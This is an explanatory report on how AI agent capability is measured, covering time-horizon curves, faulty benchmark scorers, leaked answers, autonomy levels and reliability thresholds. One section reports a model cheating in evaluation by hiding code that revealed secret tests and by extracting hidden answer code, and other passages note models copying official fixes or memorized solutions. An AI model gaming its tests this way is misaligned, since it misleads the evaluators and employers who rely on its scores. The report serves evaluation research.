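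The function *f* converts human time into difficulty for a model. In METR's version it is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimate its shape from the data, requiring only that longer tasks never become easier. Their estimate was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat, so a task that takes a person 30 minutes was hardly more difficult for these models than one that takes 2 minutes.

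Equal steps on METR's chart can therefore represent very different amounts of improvement. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon and from 30 minutes to 5 hours are both tenfold increases, but the first is much easier because an agent that can handle 3-minute tasks needs only a small improvement to handle most 30-minute ones.

To check that their curve wasn't fitting noise, the researchers divided the tasks into five groups, fitted the curve to four and predicted the results on the fifth. On average, the curve predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the revised horizons fell outside METR's confidence intervals. These are mostly older models, so the correction changes the early part of the chart more than the latest horizons.

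Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the growth has been exponential. They calculated each model's ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the results were almost identical to METR's horizons. So METR's chart may be a good measure of general ability on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

Nguyen and Fithian's analysis matters more for the new tasks, because *f* could also be flat or steep beyond the old range. If 16-hour and 40-hour tasks were about equally hard for models, an agent could reach a horizon of a working week with only a small improvement. The data they used end with Claude Mythos in May 2026, so they can't show whether this happened, but a plot of human time against estimated difficulty for the new tasks would.

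Outside software, the time a task takes people may hardly predict how difficult it is for agents. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work that found only a weak connection between the two in video understanding and in a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon would mean little in such fields, because agents would fail at many short tasks and succeed at many long ones.

### What the curve leaves open about failure

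It is tempting to read the curve as a record of an agent gradually running into trouble. If an agent had the same chance of a fatal error in every hour's worth of work, its success rate would halve with every additional *H* hours:

*p* = 0.5^(*t*/*H*)

With a 50% horizon of 8 hours, the agent would complete 3% of 40-hour tasks, compared with 20% on the logistic curve used earlier. Its 80% horizon would be 2.6 hours instead of 1.6. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both curves to models' results on a collection of mathematical programming problems. Both gave much the same ranking of the models and similar horizons. The choice of curve matters more for predictions about tasks much longer than any in the test.

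Two different kinds of agent could produce the flatter logistic curve. One might make most of its fatal errors early, so it becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. The other might have a constant error rate within each task but face tasks that vary in difficulty, so the long tasks it completes are mostly the easy ones. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that researchers can't distinguish these cases from a time-horizon curve but can do so by running the same task repeatedly.

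As with pass^k, an agent with a given average success rate succeeds twice on more tasks if its successes are concentrated in the same ones. Researchers can therefore use the rate of double successes to infer how much tasks differ in difficulty, and allow for this when they estimate how the risk of failure changes during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* applies this idea to more than 65,000 of METR's runs, but has to assume that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones. Such estimates could help someone supervising an agent decide whether to watch the beginning of a long task most closely or keep checking to the end.

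### Three horizons for one model

Even if the human times were perfect, METR would still have to decide what counts as a success. This became a serious problem in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on Time Horizon 1.1 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness.

METR defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. Both attempts could earn credit from an automatic scorer without the agent doing the work.

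There are three simple ways to treat such an attempt. Suppose an agent makes many attempts at 16-hour tasks, of which 40% succeed honestly, 40% succeed by cheating and 20% fail. With a slope of 0.6, the agent's horizon depends greatly on which one we choose.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate on 16-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure | 40% | 10 hours |
| Leave out | 67% | 36 hours |
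| Count as success | 80% | 79 hours |

The reported horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how cheating was counted. METR considers estimates reliable only up to 16 hours, so the two larger figures would be doubtful even if the model had not cheated.

None of the three ways of scoring attempts in which the agent cheats measures how well it would have done without cheating. Counting them as failures assumes that it would never have completed those tasks legitimately, which probably underestimates its ability. Leaving them out assumes that it would have succeeded as often on them as on the others, which is too generous if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting them as successes rewards the agent for defeating the scorer, and is useful only for measuring how well it can do that.

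The lowest of the three figures is the most sensible one for deciding what work to give the agent, because an employer gains nothing from a program that passes its tests but doesn't work. But even this figure depends on METR catching the cheating, since an undetected exploit counts as a success. METR also believes that the prompts in its harness can affect how often a model cheats. Fixing the faults that the model exploited, stating the rules clearly and rerunning the affected tasks would make a better test.

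## Wrong scores: faulty tests, leaked answers and shortcuts

An agent's score on a time-horizon test can be too high because the agent cheated, or too low because a faulty test rejected valid work. Four kinds of error cause these wrong scores.

- The scorer rejects a correct result. In a tax question from LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, the reference answer is $259,487, and a model answered $259,487.13. The scorer should accept any amount within about 10%, but it deletes the decimal point before reading the number. It therefore read the answer as almost $26 million and marked it wrong.
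- The scorer accepts a wrong result. A scheduling task in WorkArena++, a set of office tasks, allows at most one hour between consecutive requests. The scorer allows 24 hours, so a schedule with a two-hour gap passes.
- The task is impossible. One task in OSWorld, the predecessor of OSWorld 2.0, concerns the battery percentage of a virtual machine that reports no battery.
- The agent succeeds by a route that doesn't need the ability being tested. Suppose an agent has to repair a bug, finds the official repair in the project's history and copies it. The program now works, so the scorer is right to pass it, but the agent hasn't shown that it can repair bugs.

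Xiao and Cai (2026) found the tax and scheduling faults while auditing nine benchmarks in which models apply written rules, as reported in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*. When they corrected the tax scorer and rescored the same answers to 96 questions, the share marked correct rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.

### How faults move a score

Suppose an agent truly completes a share *p* of the tasks that can be done. The scorer rejects a share *a* of correct results and accepts a share *b* of wrong ones, and a share *m* of the tasks are impossible and always fail. The reported score is then

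score = (1 − *m*) × (*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The table applies this to a strong agent and a weak one.

| Fault | Strong agent (*p* = 90%) | Weak agent (*p* = 40%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90% | 40% |
| Scorer rejects 10% of correct results | 81% | 36% |
| Scorer accepts 10% of wrong results | 91% | 46% |
| 10% of tasks are impossible | 81% | 36% |
| All three | 74% | 38% |

Wrongful rejections lower the strong agent's score more because it produces more correct results, while wrongful acceptances mostly help the weak agent. Together, the three faults shrink the gap between the agents from 50 points to 36. The weak agent's score is still nearly right because its undeserved passes happen to almost offset its undeserved failures, so a plausible score is poor evidence that the scorer works.

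The formula leaves out success by another route because the scorer's verdict can be correct. For example, the agent that named PECAM1 after researchers had deleted it from the data gave a true answer. Whether the score is wrong in such a case depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure.

### The do-nothing test

An agent that takes no action should fail every task. Evaluators can check this easily by running the scorer on an untouched environment.

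In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench. On 24 airline tasks, the correct solution leaves the database unchanged, for example when the agent should refuse a refund that the policy forbids. An agent that never replies also leaves it unchanged, so it passes the database comparison too. One of the 24 tasks also checks the agent's messages for required information, but on the other 23, an agent that does nothing gets full marks.

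The benchmark has only about 50 airline tasks, and an agent that ignored every customer could score more than 40%. GPT-4o scored lower than that on the original tasks in 2024.

The designers could require the agent to make a specific call to look up the reservation before refusing, but the test may then fail an agent that found the same facts another way. Checking whether the agent told the customer why it refused would be closer to what an airline wants, but it requires a scorer that can judge messages, which introduces new errors.

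On 33 other tasks, the scorer rejected inaction but accepted at least one "near-miss", an attempt with one required step missing or one argument slightly wrong. It rejected an average of 53% of the near-misses on these tasks. Including the 24 airline tasks, 57 tasks had weak checks.

### Testing scorers with known answers

Zhang and colleagues built near-misses automatically from each task's reference solution. They also made harmless variations, such as an extra call that only reads data, which the scorer should accept. The scorer accepted all of these variations, so in every τ²-bench fault they found, it was too lenient.

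They used different methods for the other benchmarks in this table, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Faulty tasks | Fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ²-bench, airline and banking | 146 | 57 | Accepts a near-miss, or can't detect inaction from the database |
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 | Accepts a wrong result or rejects a correct one |
| DeepSWE (coding) | 106 | 36 | Gives full marks to a solution with a section missing |
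| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 | Gives different verdicts on identical input |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 | Accepts a defective output |

To check Agents' Last Exam, researchers had a language model read about 43,000 lines of its scoring code, and it reported 723 suspected faults. A second model tried to refute each report, and 158 survived. The researchers then wrote submissions designed to demonstrate 70 of these faults and ran them through the real scorers. The runs confirmed 36 faults in 27 tasks and refuted 2. Most of the rest were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't earn full marks in the researchers' environment. In one serious confirmed case, the scorer for a data-processing task checked only totals, so it gave full marks when every transaction was assigned to an "unknown customer".

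Counting the surviving but unconfirmed reports would raise the number of faulty tasks from 27 to 62. The true number may well be above 27, since nearly all the conclusive runs confirmed the reported fault. But the unconfirmed reports may be wrong more often, because the faults that are easiest to demonstrate may also be the most likely to be real.

The Terminal-Bench result is often given as 6 faulty tasks out of 66, or 9%, but the researchers could test only 33 tasks, so the rate among those was 18%. On the others, the reference solution failed or gave no verdict, or the environment didn't build, which the researchers attributed to their own setup. To test a task, they cut the reference solution short or damaged its output, for example by multiplying a number by 1.1. The official tests accepted 44 of 133 such attempts. Of these, 34 still met every requirement, and the other 10 exposed the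 faults in the six tasks.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that official scorers are more often too lenient than too strict. Their evidence is good for Agents' Last Exam, where 91 of the surviving reports described leniency and 29 described strictness. It is weaker for Terminal-Bench, where almost every test attempt was damaged, because an audit that submits few correct solutions of different kinds is unlikely to catch a scorer that rejects them.

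### What an audit of failures can estimate

*Veritas* mostly tested whether scorers accept bad work. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (July 2026) instead checked whether scorers reject good work. They examined 150 public trajectories that had been marked as failures, drawn from five benchmarks for agents that use websites and desktop software. Two language models judged each trajectory, and people reviewed 104 of them, including every one on which the models disagreed.

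| Benchmark | Failures examined | Correct work rejected | Broken task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |
| All | 150 | 16 (10.7%) | 7 (4.7%) |

In one WebArena task, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations and still failed. In an AssistantBench task, one search engine returned an error and another required the agent to pass a human-verification check.

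The combined estimate is that 15.3% of recorded failures in these benchmarks (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%) were not the agent's fault. This rate doesn't measure the share of all tasks that are faulty or how many recorded successes were wrong, so we can't use it to judge whether the benchmarks' scores are too low overall. If an agent passed 60 of 100 tasks and 10.7% of its 40 failures were really successes, its score should rise by about 4 points. But if 10% of its 60 passes were also wrong, its score should fall by 6 points, so the original score would be too high.

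Faulty tasks also make up a larger share of failures as agents improve, even if the benchmark doesn't change. If 10 of 100 tasks are so faulty that every agent fails them, they make up 20% of the failures of an agent that fails 50 tasks, but 50% of the failures of one that fails 20.

### Repairing Terminal-Bench

Before releasing Terminal-Bench 2.0, its designers reviewed the tasks by hand and with language models, and looked for exploits. Within months, users had filed more than 50 reports of possible faults. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the repairs made to 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1.

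In 16 tasks, the instruction and the tests disagreed. One test required the agent to leave a database file unchanged, which the instruction hadn't mentioned. In 12 tasks, something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a website, had changed since the benchmark's release. Eight tasks had problems with their computing environment, often too little memory or time. Some tasks had more than one kind of fault.

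The researchers ran 19 combinations of model and harness on both versions. Scores changed by up to 12 percentage points, and some combinations moved three places in the ranking, but the overall order stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958. Five tasks accounted for most of the change. On one of them, the average pass rate rose from 5% to 80% because the old tests had rejected valid solutions.

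Repairs could also lower scores. On a document-formatting task, the pass rate fell from 53% to 37% after the researchers fixed a fault that had given credit for wrong outputs. The two weakest agents scored lower on version 2.1 than on 2.0. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so weak agents had little to gain from the repairs.

A tight time limit is harder to classify as a fault. More than half of the failed attempts on version 2.1 ran out of time. Allowing up to 32 times the usual limit removed most of a 20-point gap between the Codex and Terminus 2 harnesses with GPT-5.4, so Terminus 2 was mostly slower rather than less capable. Buchanan and colleagues don't treat this as an error. They require the reference solution to run reliably with room to spare, typically with at least 1.5 times the resources it needs. An agent that needs longer still fails, which is reasonable if the benchmark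 is meant to reward speed, but it makes the score a poor measure of what the agent could do with more time.

### How well automated auditors match human repairs

The team's own auditing program helped find these faults. Buchanan and colleagues report that 57.1% of the tasks it flagged were in the final repair, and that it flagged 71.4% of the repaired tasks. These rates correspond to 35 flagged tasks, including 20 of the 28 that were repaired.

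Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, tested a different auditor, built on Claude Opus 4.6. They divided the maintainers' proposed fixes into 21 issues. The auditor found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches. Of its 24 findings, 14 matched one of these issues. Some of the rest were real faults that the maintainers had missed. When the researchers checked 11 findings on other tasks by hand, they fully agreed with 8.

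These figures may overstate how well the auditors find faults. The researchers treat the maintainers' fixes as independent evidence, and the maintainers had not seen this auditor's findings when they made them. But both teams checked their auditors' findings against the same set of proposed fixes, which Buchanan and colleagues' auditor had helped to compile. If language models tend to notice the same faults, and people repair the faults that models point out, a second model will look better at finding faults than it is.

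Harbor-Index, a collection of tasks from many benchmarks, provides a cleaner test of Buchanan and colleagues' auditor. Its developers reviewed 34 tasks by hand, including those the auditor had passed. They agreed with 12 of the auditor's 14 flags and also found faults it had missed, such as a wrong reference answer. Automated auditors thus seem good enough for choosing which tasks people should check first, but passing an automated audit doesn't show that a task is sound.

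Wang and colleagues also ran their method, with a newer model, on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and flagged major problems in 25.7%. When people checked a sample of 56 major findings, they fully agreed with 73%. The true share of faulty tasks could be higher or lower, because the method can miss faults and raise false alarms.

Using a language model to write replacement scorers is less promising so far. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the scorers that *Veritas* generated accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. A benchmark that adopted them would pass fewer wrong solutions but fail many correct ones.

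### SWE-bench Verified and Pro

SWE-bench shows how faulty tests and leaked answers can reinforce each other. Each task gives the agent a bug report and the code as it was before the repair, and the agent succeeds if its changes pass hidden tests from the original repair. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three reviewers per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

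By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct repair could do without. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the bug report never mentions, so a working repair that calls the function something else fails.
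- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One original repair fixed three bugs, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks chosen because a strong model struggled with them, not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. An agent that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best score at the time. The audit left out the tasks that o3 always solved, so it can't show whether their tests are too lenient.

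Some models solved tasks that should have been almost impossible, including 31 solved by GPT-5.2. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that wasn't clearly specified in the instruction, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's later release notes. This is an example of contamination, in which a model has seen the test material in training. SWE-bench's projects are public, so models can easily be trained on the repairs.

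OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, each model reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. These examples prove that the models had seen some of the material, but they don't show how much this raised their scores.

Having seen the official solution especially helps a model when the tests are too strict. If a test requires a function name that the task doesn't give, a model that can repair the bug still has to guess the name unless it remembers the solution. Once agents have solved most of the tasks with fair tests, further gains can therefore reflect exposure to the solutions more than skill. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark in which it had found less contamination.

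OpenAI withdrew that recommendation less than five months later, in July 2026, after estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in Pro were broken. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported its audit of these tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Researchers working with investigating agents judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and engineers, five to each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Some tests were too strict or accepted incomplete repairs, and some instructions pointed to the wrong behaviour or omitted requirements that the tests enforced.

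Some of these broken tasks must have been possible to pass. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but only 531 tasks were sound, even by the lower count of broken tasks. At least 56 passes must therefore have come from broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Lenient tests could explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses or memorized answers could explain others.

Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Models can take shortcuts like this even if the tests are accurate and they have never seen the task. Agents may also find stored answers or interfere with the scoring. Evaluators can prevent much of this by removing answers from the environment and running the tests where the agent can't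 alter them.

OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in how people judge them. But other evidence supports its criticism of Verified. Wang and colleagues' auditor, which made no web searches, flagged both tasks described above as examples of faulty tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed", and Epoch AI uses only the 484 tasks it could validate on its own systems.

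### Test answers in a harness

Answers can also leak through the harness. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard compared models on τ-bench's airline tasks under two harnesses. One of them, "Few Shot", showed the model worked examples before each task. The examples file contained tasks from the test itself, so the leaderboard removed all Few Shot results in December 2025, according to its page *TAU-bench Airline*.

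A leak like this can make a harness look better than it is. If the same model scores higher with the examples than without them, an evaluator could conclude that worked examples improve customer service, when the model may be copying an answer. Test answers can't reasonably count as part of the agent, whereas the extra memory management behind GPT-6 Astra's higher ARC-AGI-3 score can.

Answers leaked through the test harness are easier to deal with than answers leaked into the training data. The evaluator can delete the file that contains them and run the agent again, but can't easily remove them from a trained model. It's better to test a contaminated model on tasks written after its training ended. If these are about as hard as the old tasks, a large drop in score would suggest that the earlier score depended on memorization.

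### Repair or comparability

Buchanan and colleagues argue that designers should maintain benchmarks continuously, like software, because packages and websites will keep changing. But every repair can change the scores of agents that haven't changed. Someone comparing a Terminal-Bench 2.0 score with a later 2.1 score could mistake the effect of the repairs for progress.

Leaving the tasks unchanged would preserve a common scale, but the scale would become less accurate. As agents improve, faulty tasks account for a growing share of their failures, and more tasks break as the software they depend on changes. A frozen benchmark is still useful for comparing old and new models if its environment works and its faults are minor. However, small differences between the leading scores mean very little once those scores approach the share of tasks that are sound, as they did on SWE-bench Verified.

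Numbered versions avoid much of this conflict. Each release stays fixed and has a public list of changes, and evaluators state which one they used. They can then run some agents on both versions to see how the scores relate. For the 19 combinations tested on Terminal-Bench, the best-fitting line was

score on 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 × score on 2.0

A score of 50% on the old version would thus correspond to about 54% on the new one. The formula works better for the group than for individual agents. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored more than 7 points higher on the new version than the formula predicts.

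If a repair changes only the scorer, evaluators can apply the new scorer to saved outputs instead of rerunning the agent, as Xiao and Cai did with the tax answers. They have to rerun the agent if the repair changes what the agent saw or could do. Of the 28 repairs to Terminal-Bench, 11 changed only the tests or the reference solution. The other 17 changed the instructions, the environment or the resource limits, so evaluators cannot fully update an agent's score if its model is no longer available, even if they saved all its outputs.

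## From a benchmark score to autonomy in real work

Even with a correct scorer, a benchmark score only describes what happened in a test. An employer who wants to hand work to an agent needs to know whether the agent could do it without people directing the agent or checking and fixing its work. People use "autonomy" in three senses, which makes this harder to discuss.

### Ability, permission and use

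Take an agent that handles refunds for the online shop. The owner could ask how autonomous it is and mean any of the following.

| Sense | Question | Where to look for the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ability | Could it handle refunds correctly if nobody helped? | Tests, and checked samples of its work |
| Permission | Which refunds may it issue without approval? | The shop's rules and the software's settings |
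| Use | How often do staff direct, check or correct it? | Records of real sessions |

An agent's ability doesn't determine what it is allowed to do or how closely people check its work. An agent that could handle every refund may have permission to issue only those under $50, and cautious staff may review each one before it goes out. A careless owner might let an agent that handles refunds badly give one to anyone who asks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) draws part of this distinction by calling an agent's performance on benchmarks its capability and its independence from the user its autonomy.

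That definition of autonomy comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which proposes five levels, each named after the role left to the user. The descriptions below also draw on the summary in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), and the last column applies them to the shop.

| Level | What the user does | The refund agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
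| L1: Operator | Directs every action | Issues a refund when a clerk tells it to |
| L2: Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over at any point | Drafts a reply, which a clerk edits while the agent looks up the payment |
| L3: Consultant | Supplies expertise and preferences when the agent asks | Runs the case, but asks a clerk whether to offer an exchange |
| L4: Approver | Approves risky actions and steps in after failures | Asks for approval of refunds above $50 |
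| L5: Observer | Reads the activity logs and can press an emergency off switch | Issues every refund by itself |

Feng and colleagues put OpenAI's browsing agent Operator at L2, the coding agent Devin at L4 and The AI Scientist, a system that writes research papers, at L5. A level describes how developers have divided control between the user and the agent, so the ranking doesn't mean that The AI Scientist is the most capable of the three. A developer could run one model at L1 in one product and at L5 in another. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) accordingly treats the level as a decision about where to place checkpoints and who answers for mistakes. In an older scheme from 2023, which *Defining AI Agents* also describes, higher levels of autonomy are expected to arrive as models become more capable. The two schemes are easy to confuse because both use the term "consultant", which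 refers to the user in Feng and colleagues' scheme and to the AI in the older one.

L4 can become L5 without anyone deciding it should. A shop's rules may require a person to approve each refund, but a clerk who approves 200 a day without reading them isn't supervising the agent. Feng and colleagues list such "meaningless approvals" among the unsolved problems at L4.

Benchmarks also run agents at different levels of autonomy. On Terminal-Bench the agent gets no help during an attempt, which matches L5, while on OSWorld 2.0 it can ask a simulated user questions, which is closer to L3. An OSWorld 2.0 score may therefore overstate how well the agent would do with nobody to ask.

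### From a score to a job

A shop owner might reason that an agent scored 90% on customer-service tasks, so it can run the shop's customer service by itself. The conclusion needs five premises:

1. The score is correct.
2. The tasks represent the work.
3. The conditions of the test match those of the job.
4. The agent is reliable enough, given what its errors cost.
5. People allow it to act.

The first four are about ability, and the last is about permission. If one of them is false, the agent may still be able to do the job, but the score is no longer a good reason for the owner to think so.

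A benchmark score may be wrong because the scorer is faulty or the answers have leaked. Evaluators can address these problems in a particular benchmark by auditing the tasks, estimating the error rates and rescoring the saved results. This is harder for long, open-ended work, where no program can recognize a good result and experts may disagree about what counts as one.

### Whether the tasks represent the work

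Benchmark designers need tasks that they can state clearly and score at the end, and these may be the parts of a job that agents do best. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks of digital work outside coding and found the tasks well-defined and relatively self-contained. They conclude that even high scores would not imply that agents could automate whole professions. However, they argue that progress on these benchmarks should still go along with real usefulness, because the tasks resemble things people pay for.

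One of the three, the Remote Labor Index, comes especially close to paid work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* to measure how far AI can automate remote work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, its 240 projects come from the freelance market and cover 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis and video animation. They represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, about 25 per project on average. An agent attempts each project from start to finish. According to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators then compare the result with a paid professional's work. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

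The Decoder reported these rates in mid-2026.

| Agent | Automation rate |
| --- | --- |
| Best agent at launch (October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

The best result rose from 6 projects to about 39 in under a year, and these results predate GPT-6 Astra. The best agent still fell short of the professional on five projects out of six. That standard is demanding, since a client might accept slightly worse work at a tenth of the price. But the index is too easy in another respect, because it leaves out finding the client, agreeing on what the client wants and revising the work after complaints.

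These rates look low next to METR's estimate that recent models complete half of the software tasks that take a person about a week. The average freelance project takes less time than that, and a few very large projects could be pulling the average up. Part of the difference in success rates must come from the type of work. A program can test code many times while the agent works, but an agent designing a kitchen has no similar way to check whether the client would like it.

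An average over many tasks can also hide the ones that decide whether an agent can work alone. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls models "jagged" because they perform at expert level on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. A job usually includes both kinds of task. OpenAI's November 2026 figures on how often agents completed its researchers' tasks by themselves show the same unevenness. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds the August-to-October rates for broader categories of work.

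| Kind of work | Completed without help |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

If a project required the agent to launch a training run, monitor it and write the code to serve the resulting model, it would complete all three tasks 7% of the time, assuming success at each was independent. The average of the three success rates is 46%, which would make the agent look much more capable.

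### Engineering without research

A job can also involve something that the tests don't cover at all. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, looked for this in AI research using what they call a "shadow evaluation". They gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The papers' authors then graded the results.

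Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the original authors rejected both papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same result.

Two papers can't establish how often agents fail at research, and authors who have spent months on one approach may undervalue another. But the method doesn't rely on ordinary peer review of AI-written papers, in which overworked reviewers give inconsistent verdicts. The result also fits the failures in *Into the Unknown*, in which nine agents produced 135 papers, none of which met the scientists' conditions. A benchmark that scored only the engineering could have given the agents full marks on both NeurIPS questions, which would have misled anyone who treated engineering skill as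 a measure of research ability.

### Whether the conditions match

Even when the task is the right one, a test usually provides complete instructions, working tools and clean files, whereas real requests leave things out and real software breaks. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of self-replication, for example, agents succeeded at separate steps that a system would need to copy itself to other computers, but the institute did not expect this success in simplified environments to carry over to real conditions.

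Designers can make a test messier, as DuMateBench did with requests from real sessions and deliberately unreliable tools. Any such test still depends on the designers' guesses about what goes wrong in practice, so records of actual work are better evidence.

In September 2026, OpenAI published such records for its own research organization. An agent-based classifier read sessions in which researchers had used coding agents, judged whether the agent had succeeded, and estimated how long the task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. A record of successes alone would therefore be weak evidence of autonomy.

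The figures also leave out sessions whose outcome the classifier could not determine. If unclear outcomes are more common in hard or vaguely specified work, excluding them makes agents look better than they are. OpenAI describes its measurements as preliminary.

OpenAI's November report gives the rates at which agents finished tasks on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
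| --- | --- | --- |
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Both rates rose greatly in seven months. OpenAI cautions that some of the increase may reflect a change in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Such a change could raise the success rate, if researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more of it, or lower it, if they come to trust agents with harder work. OpenAI could separate these effects from real improvement by saving a set of tasks from March, with their files, and running each new model on them.

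### Nine minutes or a working week

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that such data contradict the best-known charts of AI progress. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own data would give because he allows for ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores are roughly six hours for Google (41 times his figure) and nine hours for OpenAI (33 times).

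Some of that gap comes from how human time is measured. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows the field might be as much as ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates describe such experts and the full factor of ten applies, a 33-fold gap shrinks to about threefold. Naam is right that a factor of ten is too small to explain the whole gap, but it could explain most of it. Nobody has published a comparison that times METR's contractors and a company's own researchers on the same tasks, which would settle the matter.

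A rough calculation shows that the choice of 80% also matters a great deal. It uses METR's type of curve and treats each range in OpenAI's table as a single task length near its middle (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The curve rests on only two points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, the calculation supports one of Naam's main claims, that the length of task agents can complete at 80% success has grown slowly. At 50% success, the length doubled in about five months, which is not very far from the 3.6 months METR found on its own tasks. Agents got much better at longer tasks they used to fail, which made the curve flatter, but they did not become dependable on much longer tasks than before.

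Naam goes further and says that the benchmark charts are wrong as descriptions of the real world. That is fair if someone takes a 40-hour horizon to mean that they can leave an agent alone for a week. But the data come from two companies and mostly concern one kind of work, at which the agents are improving quickly. The charts seem to be better evidence of the direction of progress than of what an agent can do now in a particular office.

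### How reliable is reliable enough

An agent that succeeds 46% of the time sounds useless as an unsupervised worker, but it depends on what a mistake costs. If a correct result is worth *V* and a wrong one that nobody catches costs *L*, then letting the agent work unchecked pays off on average when its success rate *p* satisfies

*p* > *L* / (*V* + *L*)

The table takes a task worth $100 when done correctly, and ignores the price of running the agent.

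| Cost of an uncaught error | Success rate needed |
| --- | --- |
| $25 | 20% |
| $100 | 50% |
| $900 | 90% |
| $9,900 | 99% |

An agent that suggests names for a new product can be wrong most of the time, but paying invoices leaves much less room for error. The same benchmark score may therefore be far more than enough for the first job and nowhere near enough for the second.

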